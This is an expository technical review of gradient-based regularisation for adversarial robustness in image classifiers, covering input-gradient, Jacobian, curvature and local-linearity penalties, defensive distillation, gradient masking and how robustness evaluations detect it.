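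The match with double backpropagation is not quite exact, because Drucker and Le Cun's penalty squares the norm. The squared penalty pushes strongly on large gradients and very little on small ones, while the unsquared penalty pushes equally on the norm of every gradient.

If training uses only attacked images, as in the min–max problem, the weight doubles to ε. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) derived this version in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*. They call the average gradient norm a total variation penalty, after a method for removing noise from images.

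The equivalence extends to the weight updates. Adversarial training normally treats the perturbation as fixed when it computes the weight gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues worried that the network therefore could not anticipate how the attacker would react to new weights. To first order, treating the perturbation as fixed does not change the weight gradient, because the attacker has already chosen the best perturbation for the linear estimate and a slight adjustment to it would make no difference. Their experiments are consistent with this. Attacks that training could differentiate through, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient, regularised the network less than FGSM did.

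The logistic example shows how good the approximation is. An ℓ2 attack lowers the margin by 5ε.

| ε | Increase predicted by the penalty, (ε/2)‖g‖₂ | Actual increase in the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00298 | 0.00305 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The actual increase is about 2% above the prediction at the smaller budget and 25% above it at the larger one. The loss curves upwards, so its slope at the clean image underestimates how much the attacker can raise it farther away. Adversarial training includes this curvature because it measures the loss at the attacked image, whereas the penalty uses only that slope. How much this matters for deep networks depends on how quickly their gradients change within the budget.

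### Training with random noise

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had earlier proved a similar result for random changes. (Tikhonov regularisation is a classical method that penalises the squared derivatives of a function to keep it smooth.) Suppose that training adds noise with variance η² to every input value. Expanding the network's outputs around the clean input gives three kinds of term:

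- The first-order terms average to zero, because the noise is as likely to raise an output as to lower it.
- One second-order term contains the squared slopes of the outputs.
- Another second-order term contains the curvature of each output, multiplied by that output's error.

The curvature term is awkward because it can be negative without limit. Bishop showed that it vanishes at the minimum of the total error. There, each output equals the average target for its input, apart from a correction of order η², so the errors average out. For a squared-error loss, what remains is

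(η²/2) Σ (∂y_k/∂x_i)², summed over all outputs k and inputs i,

which is a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian. For the cross-entropy with separate sigmoid outputs, each squared slope is divided by y_k(1 − y_k).

The proof assumes that the noise is small, has zero mean and is uncorrelated from one input value to another. It also assumes that the data set is large and that the network is flexible enough to reach the average target everywhere. Under these conditions, the two objectives have the same minimum but can differ at other settings of the weights.

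Finlay and Oberman describe training with noise as equivalent to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, but for the gradient of the loss this is true only on average. In logistic regression, if the classifier gives an image probability p of belonging to class 1, the noise penalty is proportional to p(1 − p)‖w‖₂². The squared norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p)²‖w‖₂² if the image is in class 1 and p²‖w‖₂² if it is in class 0. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, a share p of the images given this probability belongs to class 1, so the squared norm averages p(1 − p)‖w‖₂² over them.

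The result is another reason why noise protects so little. The penalty from noise is proportional to the square of the noise level, whereas the penalty from adversarial training is proportional to ε. In the logistic example, adding +0.1 or −0.1 at random to each pixel value raises the average loss by about 0.013, while the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 raises it by 0.114, even with only two pixel values.

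### Where the squared norm comes from

A hard limit on the size of the attack leads to a penalty on the norm of the input gradient, but most implementations penalize the squared norm. Finlay and Oberman show that the squared norm arises if the attacker may make a change v of any size, but ‖v‖²/(2δ) is subtracted from the loss the attacker tries to maximize. A larger number δ penalizes large changes less. Unlike a hard limit, this gradual penalty takes account of changes at every distance.

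Suppose that the loss exceeds its linear estimate by at most ½C‖v‖², where C is the largest upward curvature of the loss. For a change of length r, the attacker's gain minus the cost is then at most

r‖g‖_* + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ) = r‖g‖_* − r²(1 − δC)/(2δ).

This is a downward-opening parabola in r if δ is less than 1/C. Its peak is at r = δ‖g‖_*/(1 − δC), where its height is

(λ/2)‖g‖_*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC).

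So the gradient-penalised loss is an upper bound on the loss that this kind of adversarial training minimises. (The paper writes the remainder as C‖v‖², without the ½, but its value of λ requires the ½.) The square appears because the attacker goes farther where the slope is steeper. The length of the attack is λ‖g‖_*, so doubling the slope doubles both the distance and the gain per unit of distance. An attacker with a hard budget of δ moves the same distance on every image and gains δ‖g‖_* to first order. (The paper prints 1/δ in place of δ here, which would make the penalty fall as the budget grows.)

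In the logistic example, the largest curvature is C = 25/4 = 6.25, so δ must be below 0.16. With δ = 0.1, λ is 0.267 and the bound is 0.127 + 0.047 = 0.174. The attacker's best result, after subtracting the penalty for perturbing the input, is 0.152. For a deep network, nobody knows C, so practitioners tune λ. The proof also assumes a network and loss with continuous second derivatives, which a ReLU network does not have.

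### Replacing the second differentiation

Double backpropagation did not scale well to large networks in Finlay and Oberman's experience, so they estimate the gradient norm from two values of the loss:

1. Compute the input gradient g by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Divide g by its ℓ2 norm to get a direction d of length 1. From here on, treat d as a constant.
3. Move the image a short distance h along d and compute the loss there. They used h = 0.01.
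4. Use ((J(x + hd) − J(x))/h)² as the estimate of ‖g‖₂², and backpropagate through it to the weights.

In the logistic example, the loss rises from 0.1269 to 0.1330 over a distance of 0.01. This gives an estimated slope of 0.609 and a squared slope of 0.371, while the exact squared slope is 0.355. The estimate is too high because the loss curves upwards. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful because training that reduces the estimate also discourages curvature.

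For defence against ℓ∞ attacks, the direction becomes d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values. Dividing by √N gives d an ℓ2 length of 1. The slope in this direction is ‖g‖₁/√N, so the squared estimate approximates ‖g‖₁²/N. For a gradient of (3, −4), this is 24.5, while ‖g‖₁² is 49. If all images are the same size, λ can absorb the factor of 1/N, but a λ tuned on small images will penalise ‖g‖₁² less strongly on larger ones.

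The image x + hd is an FGSM example with a very small perturbation. For CIFAR-10, each pixel value changes by 0.01/√3072, or about a twentieth of one step in an 8-bit image. The penalty is therefore the squared difference between the loss on the clean image and the loss on this slightly perturbed one, divided by h².

This procedure takes as many operations as double backpropagation or FGSM training by Etmann's count, about two ordinary training passes. Finlay and Oberman nevertheless measured a speed gain of roughly 10% on MNIST-sized networks and 50% on CIFAR-10. The gain presumably comes from factors the count omits, such as memory use and the calculation of weight gradients.

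| Training method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1 hours | 20 hours |
| Gradient penalty by finite differences | 5.1–5.2 hours | 33–34 hours |
| Adversarial training with 7-step attacks | 10.8–12.1 hours | not run |

A gradient penalty takes less computation than adversarial training mostly because adversarial training uses attacks with several gradient steps. A seven-step attack needs seven forward and backward passes before the weight update begins. One-step adversarial training would not have this disadvantage.

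### Penalties on the Jacobian

In the worked example, we saw that the gradient of the loss can shrink just because the network becomes more confident. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, also note that when the cross-entropy or squared-error loss is small, its gradient is small, even if the network's outputs still change quickly with the input. Several related methods therefore penalise the outputs directly. In the table, z_k is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes.

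| Method | What it keeps small | Cost of exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | ‖∇_x J‖₂² | one double backpropagation |
| Jacobian penalty | ‖∇_x z_k‖₂², summed over all classes | K double backpropagations |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | ‖∇_x z_k − ∇_x z_j‖₂², summed over all pairs of classes | K(K − 1)/2 differences, from K gradients |
| Limit on layer norms | the most that each layer can stretch a change | one calculation per layer, for all images |

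The sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian is the square of its Frobenius norm. For a linear classifier, penalizing this sum is ordinary weight decay. In the logistic example, the squared slope of the score is 25 at every image and every level of confidence, so only shrinking the weights can reduce it. Contractive autoencoders penalize the same norm of the encoder's Jacobian.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, add the Jacobian penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training has finished, so that it can be used on existing networks. Their justification is a lower bound. To first order, the shortest ℓ2 change that alters the label is at least

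(lead of the top logit over the runner-up) / (√2 × Frobenius norm of the Jacobian).

The cross-entropy increases the lead, and the penalty reduces the norm. On an MNIST network, the penalty cut the average norm from 0.14 to 0.03 on clean digits and from 0.19 to 0.055 on digits altered by DeepFool. Adversarial training left the average norm on clean digits at 0.14. Penalising the Jacobian of an earlier layer instead generally gave less robustness.

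Wu and Li connect this penalty to adversarial training by bounding the first-order adversarial loss. For an ℓ∞ attack with the cross-entropy loss, the bound is J plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian. For an ℓ2 attack, a similar bound uses the squared Frobenius norm. These bounds can be much too high because they assume the worst possible combination of logits, whatever the network predicts. Wu and Li therefore multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor.

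The main drawback of the exact Jacobian penalty is the amount of computation it requires. For a ten-layer network with ten classes, Etmann's formulas give 300 operations for the penalty alone, compared with 39 for a complete step of double backpropagation. A shortcut for ReLU networks combines the forward-backward passes of all the classes into one and reduces the 300 to 219. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the exact penalty is impractical even with this shortcut.

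Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian instead of computing it exactly. They draw a random vector v of length 1 in the space of logits, compute the gradient of v·z with respect to the input, where z is the vector of logits, and multiply the gradient's squared length by K, the number of classes. The average of this estimate over all directions v is exactly the squared Frobenius norm. For example, if there are two classes and the logits have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), the exact value is 9 + 1 = 10. The estimate is 2 × 9 = 18 when v is (1, 0) and 2 × 1 = 2 when v is (0, 1), and the average of the two is 10.

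A single estimate is noisy, but the errors largely cancel across a batch. With 100 images per batch and one random direction per image, Hoffman and colleagues got almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as with the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small MNIST network and up to about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The penalty reduced the MNIST network's average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Weight decay reduced the norm only to 4.6. (These norms are not comparable with those of Jakubovitz and Giryes, who used a different network.)

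*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reported that a random projection loses no accuracy. It also found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits works somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities.

### Differences between classes, and limits on layers

The Jacobian penalty discourages some slopes that cannot change the label. If two logits both have the gradient (3, 4), a small change to the image shifts both by the same amount, but the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is still 50. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalises only the differences between the gradients of different classes, and these are zero here. Like the cross-entropy, this penalty does not change when the same function is added to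 every logit.

The penalty comes from a proven guarantee about how far an image can change before its label does. Let c be the predicted class and z_j the logit for class j. For each other class j, the guarantee uses the ratio of the lead z_c − z_j at the image to the largest dual norm of ∇z_c − ∇z_j within a distance R of the image. The label cannot change within a distance equal to the smallest of these ratios, or within R if that is smaller. For example, if the top logit leads every other by 2 and no gradient difference has a dual norm above 5 within a distance of 1, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.4.

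This guarantee covers every possible attack, but it depends on the largest gradient difference in a whole region. Minimising the training penalty tends to improve the guarantee, but a low penalty is not itself a guarantee because it measures the differences only at the training images. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the regional maximum only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the calculation grows rapidly with depth.

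Jakubovitz and Giryes count K(K − 1)/2 norms in the cross-Lipschitz penalty for K classes, which is 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for 1,000. Most of this computation is avoidable because the sum over all pairs equals K times the sum of the squared distances between each logit's gradient and the average gradient. A program therefore needs only the K gradients, as for the Jacobian penalty.

The remaining approach, which Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, limits the weights instead of measuring any gradient. Parseval networks, for example, keep the Lipschitz constant of each hidden layer below 1. This avoids a second differentiation, but the product of the layers' norms is a loose upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. Finlay and colleagues point out that the gap between the product and the true constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

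Hein and Andriushchenko have a more basic objection to global limits, which is that even an ideal robust classifier would have a high global Lipschitz constant. It would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them, with most images safely away from the sharp changes. In their tests on networks with a single hidden layer, guarantees based on the local slope were always larger than global ones based on the product of norms, by a factor of up to eight.

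## When does a small input gradient not mean a robust network?

An input-gradient penalty lowers the slope of the loss at the training images, but the slope can be larger at nearby images that an attacker can reach. An adversarial example can therefore lie close to an image where the slope is small. Finlay and Oberman worked out what else must hold for a small gradient to guarantee robustness.

### Three conditions for robustness

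Suppose a network is always right when its loss is below some level ℓ₀. For the cross-entropy with two classes, ℓ₀ is log 2, or 0.693, which is the loss at a probability of ½. An attacker then has to raise the loss from its present value ℓ(x) to ℓ₀. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, a change v raises it by at most L‖v‖, so any successful change satisfies

‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L.

This Lipschitz bound is often far too low, because L is the steepest slope at any input. Finlay and Oberman's local bound uses the slope at the image itself and allows for the error of the straight-line prediction. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the true loss can exceed that prediction, over all images and all changes of size up to ε. No adversarial example lies closer than ε if

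(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖_* ≥ ε.

A network is therefore robust at an image if its loss is well below ℓ₀, its input gradient is small and its linearisation error is small. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. The examples below use a margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It is negative when the network classifies the image correctly and zero at the decision boundary, so ℓ₀ = 0.

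| Case | Loss at the image | Slope at the image | Linearisation error | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss too close to ℓ₀ | −0.05 | 5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gradient too large | −2 | 200 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Linearisation error too large | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

In the last case, the loss stays flat for a distance of 0.006 and then climbs with a slope of 500. The gradient at the image is zero, yet the boundary is 40 times closer than in the baseline.

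Nobody can compute L or ω(ε) exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated them by sampling batches of images and extrapolating to the extremes, so the resulting bounds are not guaranteed, and the local bound failed on some test images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a strong ℓ2 penalty, the nearest adversarial example their attacks found was 0.81 away on average. The Lipschitz bound gave 0.30 and the local bound gave 0.50.

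### A smaller gradient at the same distance

The logistic classifier with weights (3, 4) shows how a gradient can shrink without any gain in robustness. Its margin on the image (0.4, 0.2) is 2. Multiplying both weights by the same number does not move the boundary, but it greatly changes the gradient of the cross-entropy.

| Weights | Margin | Cross-entropy | ℓ2 norm of its gradient | Distance to the boundary |
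|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.596 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| (6, 8) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.180 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| (30, 40) | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000001 | 20/50 = 0.4 |

With λ = 1, doubling the weights lowers the penalised objective from 0.305 to 0.034. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network overconfident. Misclassified images partly limit this effect, because their gradients grow with the weights, but a deep network often has few misclassified training images left.

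The condition on linearisation error fails here. Extrapolating the cross-entropy in a straight line gives a distance to the boundary of 0.95 with the original weights and 3.75 with doubled weights, but the true distance is 0.4 in both cases.

A margin loss computed from the logits avoids this problem. Doubling the weights changes the loss from −2 to −4 and its slope from 5 to 10, so a penalty on the slope would rise, while the local bound, which is the ratio of margin to slope, stays at exactly 0.4. Halving the weights would lower the penalty but also halve the margin, so the ratio is more informative than the slope alone. The margin should be computed from logits because a margin between probabilities flattens out as confidence grows, just as the cross-entropy does.

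### Defensive distillation

Gradient masking is the name for a state in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that changes the softmax. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before taking exponentials, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

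1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

In the original tests of defensive distillation, attack success fell from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke it on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes, and got the network to output their chosen label for 96.4% of images.

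Distillation makes a deep network's logits larger, as multiplying the weights does for the logistic classifier. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has its logits divided by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. In their longer study, Carlini and Wagner measured the average ℓ1 norm of the logits at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. Logits that large make the probabilities almost exactly 0 and 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

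Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the margin between logits, succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change they needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so the distilled networks were slightly harder to fool. The temperature T did not explain this, since the average distance to an adversarial example on MNIST showed no relation to T (a correlation of −0.05), even though raising T from 1 to 100 had cut an older attack's success from 91% to 0.5%. Dividing the logits by T again made the L-BFGS attack work but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

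Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM examples made for distilled MNIST networks were usually identical to the original images, because the gradient of the loss for the true label had vanished. Examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled ones, and so did a targeted attack, which uses the loss for a wrong label. Distillation had not removed the gradient of that loss. In the logistic example, its norm is p‖w‖₂, which rises from 4.4 to 9.8 when the weights double.

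### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation was not an isolated mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence itself spoils the gradient. They distinguish three kinds:

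- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no derivative, such as rounding pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices, so a single gradient is a poor guide to the average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long computation, such as repeatedly adjusting the image before classifying it.

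In each case the attacker can substitute a better-behaved estimate of the slope. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The exception was Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, and which their attack beat on 45% of MNIST images. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
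|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros to make the network less linear. Adversarial training without it keeps about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so adding the encoding reduced robustness. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on strong adversarial examples. The original paper's results already contained a warning sign, since examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67% while a white-box attack left it at 80%.

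The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either defence below the level its inventors had claimed.

Researchers have kept breaking defences in the same way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the 2018–2020 defences they re-tested, and concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) re-examined defences that compress an image and restore it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, showed classic gradient masking, and attacks designed around it succeeded. Versions that restore realistic detail lost only a little accuracy, although they showed signs of masking at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

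The same error has occurred in research on privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data, and some defences work by changing the gradients that these attacks follow. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that fixed attacks had made recent defences look better than they were. With adapted attacks, a model's adversarial robustness was a much more reliable predictor of its privacy.

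### Masking that training produces

Training can produce gradient masking even when nobody designs it into the network. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps and tested them with a much stronger attack at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
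|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

Networks trained with one or two attack steps learned to make the loss curve so sharply that a short attack moved in the wrong direction. The loss differed from its linear approximation by as much as about 10 within the allowed perturbation size, compared with about 0.1 for networks trained with four or more steps.

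ReLU networks are a hard case for gradient penalties because their logits consist of flat pieces and the gradient jumps at each kink between them. The loss with a zero gradient in the first table of this section needs only one ReLU unit. At a distance r from the image in the harmful direction, it is

−2 + 500 · max(0, r − 0.006).

The unit is off at this image, so the penalty is zero. The penalty's derivative with respect to the weight of 500 is also zero, so the penalty at this image does nothing to reduce that weight during gradient descent. Other training images may switch the unit on, but the penalty at this one does not reflect the large weight.

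### Penalties on curvature

One remedy is to penalise how fast the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) motivated this penalty in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by showing that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made its loss curve much less around the test images. Single-step FGSM then did nearly as well as 20-step PGD. At a budget of 4/255, the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

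To relate curvature to robustness, they approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the input gradient and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The shortest ℓ2 change that fools the network then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

When c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the bound is 1 with almost no curvature, 0.5 with ν = 4, and 0.2 with ν = 40. If the curvature stays at 40 and the gradient shrinks to zero, the bound rises only to √(2c/ν), or 0.22. A penalty that reduces the gradient but not the curvature would therefore barely raise the bound here.

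This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A loss that is linear in the input leaves a network much more vulnerable when its slope is steep than when it is shallow.

Curvature regularisation minimises

ℓ(x) + λ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²,

where z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the input gradient and h is a fixed distance. The penalty compares the gradients at two points, so it can register kinks that lie between them. The exact second derivative of a ReLU network's logits is zero within each piece and would miss them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. The cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02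 for random directions.

The penalty was applied to already trained networks for 20 passes through the data. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a wide residual network kept 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 steps, and was 44.5% under an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Qin and colleagues measured 37.57% when they tested a published network of this kind with a stronger attack, so the network had gained real robustness, but somewhat less than the PGD results indicated.

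*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea from sampled images to guarantees by bounding the curvature of a whole network from its layers. The bound is used to certify a safe distance around an image and to penalize curvature during training.

### Penalties on the linearisation error

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearisation error directly. Their measure of it at an image is

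γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

By the triangle inequality, no change within the budget can alter the loss by more than |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Local linearity regularisation therefore minimises

ℓ(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δ* · ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the change at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. Each training step has to search for δ*, much as adversarial training searches for the worst attack, but a short search is enough. With only two steps and no gradient term (μ = 0), the method still gave 44.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, where two-step adversarial training gave 0%.

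The method can work without the gradient term because cross-entropy is never negative. If the loss is small at an image and nearly linear around it, its gradient must also be small. Otherwise, moving against the gradient to the edge of the perturbation budget would make the loss negative. Qin and colleagues found that the gradient term still helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

They compared the method with their own versions of its rivals, all using softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU.

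| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature regularisation | 45.51% | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 49.79% | 39.70% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 50.53% | not competitive |
| Local linearity regularisation | 52.81% | 47.00% |

On ImageNet, training took 7 hours instead of 36 because the search needed 2 steps instead of 30. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images and a weaker attack than the one used on CIFAR-10. At 16/255 the method did no better than adversarial training. It kept 6.1% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy dropped to 51.2%.

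A plain gradient penalty may also reduce curvature if the network is smooth. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found the penalty far more effective with smooth units than with ReLUs. In a smooth vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it reduced the average curvature at clean images from about a million to 0.79, close to the 0.75 of an adversarially trained network. But the gradient and curvature rose faster along the path of an attack than they did in the adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. suggest that the penalty may overfit to the clean images, where it is computed.

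### How to tell robustness from masking

An attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse. Most of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list are violations of this rule, and researchers can look for them with a few checks:

- **Attacks without gradients.** If random search or a score-based attack finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are misleading PGD.
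- **Transfer.** Examples made for another network should not work better than examples made for the network itself.
- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows and reach 0% when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- **More steps and restarts.** An attack with many steps should beat FGSM, and further steps should eventually stop making a difference.
- **Certified bounds.** Masking cannot inflate a proven lower limit on robust accuracy.

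The check on budgets exposed a recent case in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked image classifiers for use in elections. With no limit on the change to the input, an attack should reduce accuracy to 0%, but one iterative attack left a small residual network with 16%. Every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss had this problem with that network, while the single-step FGSM did reach 0% on one version of the data.

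Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran most of these checks on their gradient-penalised transformer, at a budget of 4/255.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct attack, 100-step PGD | 54% accuracy |
| Examples transferred from an adversarially trained network | 63.59% accuracy |
| AutoAttack, which includes an attack without gradients | 51.58% accuracy |
| Twice as many steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks | attack success up by 0.02 points |
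| Further attacks with other losses | attack success up by 0.08 points |
| Budgets up to 32/255 | accuracy falls smoothly towards 0% |

None of these results suggests masking. The evidence for earlier gradient-penalised networks is weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks resisted transferred examples better than direct attacks, as expected without masking, but the accuracy tests used only single-step attacks. Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images from each data set with PGD and three other methods, including the label-only Boundary Attack, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. PGD found the smallest change for most images, but another attack beat it on a significant share, so PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

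Finlay and Oberman also certified robustness by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. They certified 53% of CIFAR-10 test images against every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25, and 37% up to 0.5. An undefended network scored 10% and 8%, no better than guessing. The best smoothing method of the time, which included adversarial training, certified 74% and 57%. These guarantees apply to the averaged predictions and not to a single pass through the network, but gradient masking cannot have produced them.

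## How much robustness do input-gradient penalties give?

On ImageNet, a network trained with an input-gradient penalty can be nearly as robust as a comparable adversarially trained one. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 51.6% accuracy for the penalised network under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Earlier penalised networks were much less robust, but several early tests used attacks too weak to show this.

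Most of the evidence dates from before 2025 and is out of date, because the best adversarially trained networks have improved a lot since these comparisons. The strength of the attacks also varies between studies.

| Study | Data | Strongest attacks used |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017 | MNIST, SVHN, notMNIST | single-step attacks for accuracy, iterative ones for a study with people |
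| Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | DeepFool |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | PGD with a very small budget |
| Finlay and Oberman, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | PGD and three other attacks, keeping the best for each image |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack |
| Wu and Li, 2024 | MNIST | 20-step PGD |

The tests by Finlay and Oberman and by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues are the most reliable of these, because both included attacks that work without gradients.

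### Early tests with weak attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on greyscale images of digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared the penalty with defensive distillation and with adversarial training using FGSM at ε = 0.3.

The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks well. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in training, and the penalty was generally better above that.

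Direct attacks were more successful, and Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that their penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks. But adversarial examples made for a penalised network also fooled all the other networks, including those with both defences. An attacker without access to the target could therefore attack it effectively by training a penalised substitute and making examples for that.

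Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty gives at least as much robustness as adversarial training, but they compared it with one-step adversarial training, which is a weak baseline. Qin and colleagues later found that one-step training left a CIFAR-10 network with 0% accuracy under a strong attack.

Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the Jacobian of the logits instead of the gradient of the loss. They measured robustness by the size of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length.

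| Training | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST change needed | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
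| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the change DeepFool needed to fool the network, and adding adversarial training raised it to about five times the original. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost the same. The Jacobian penalty also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM on both data sets.

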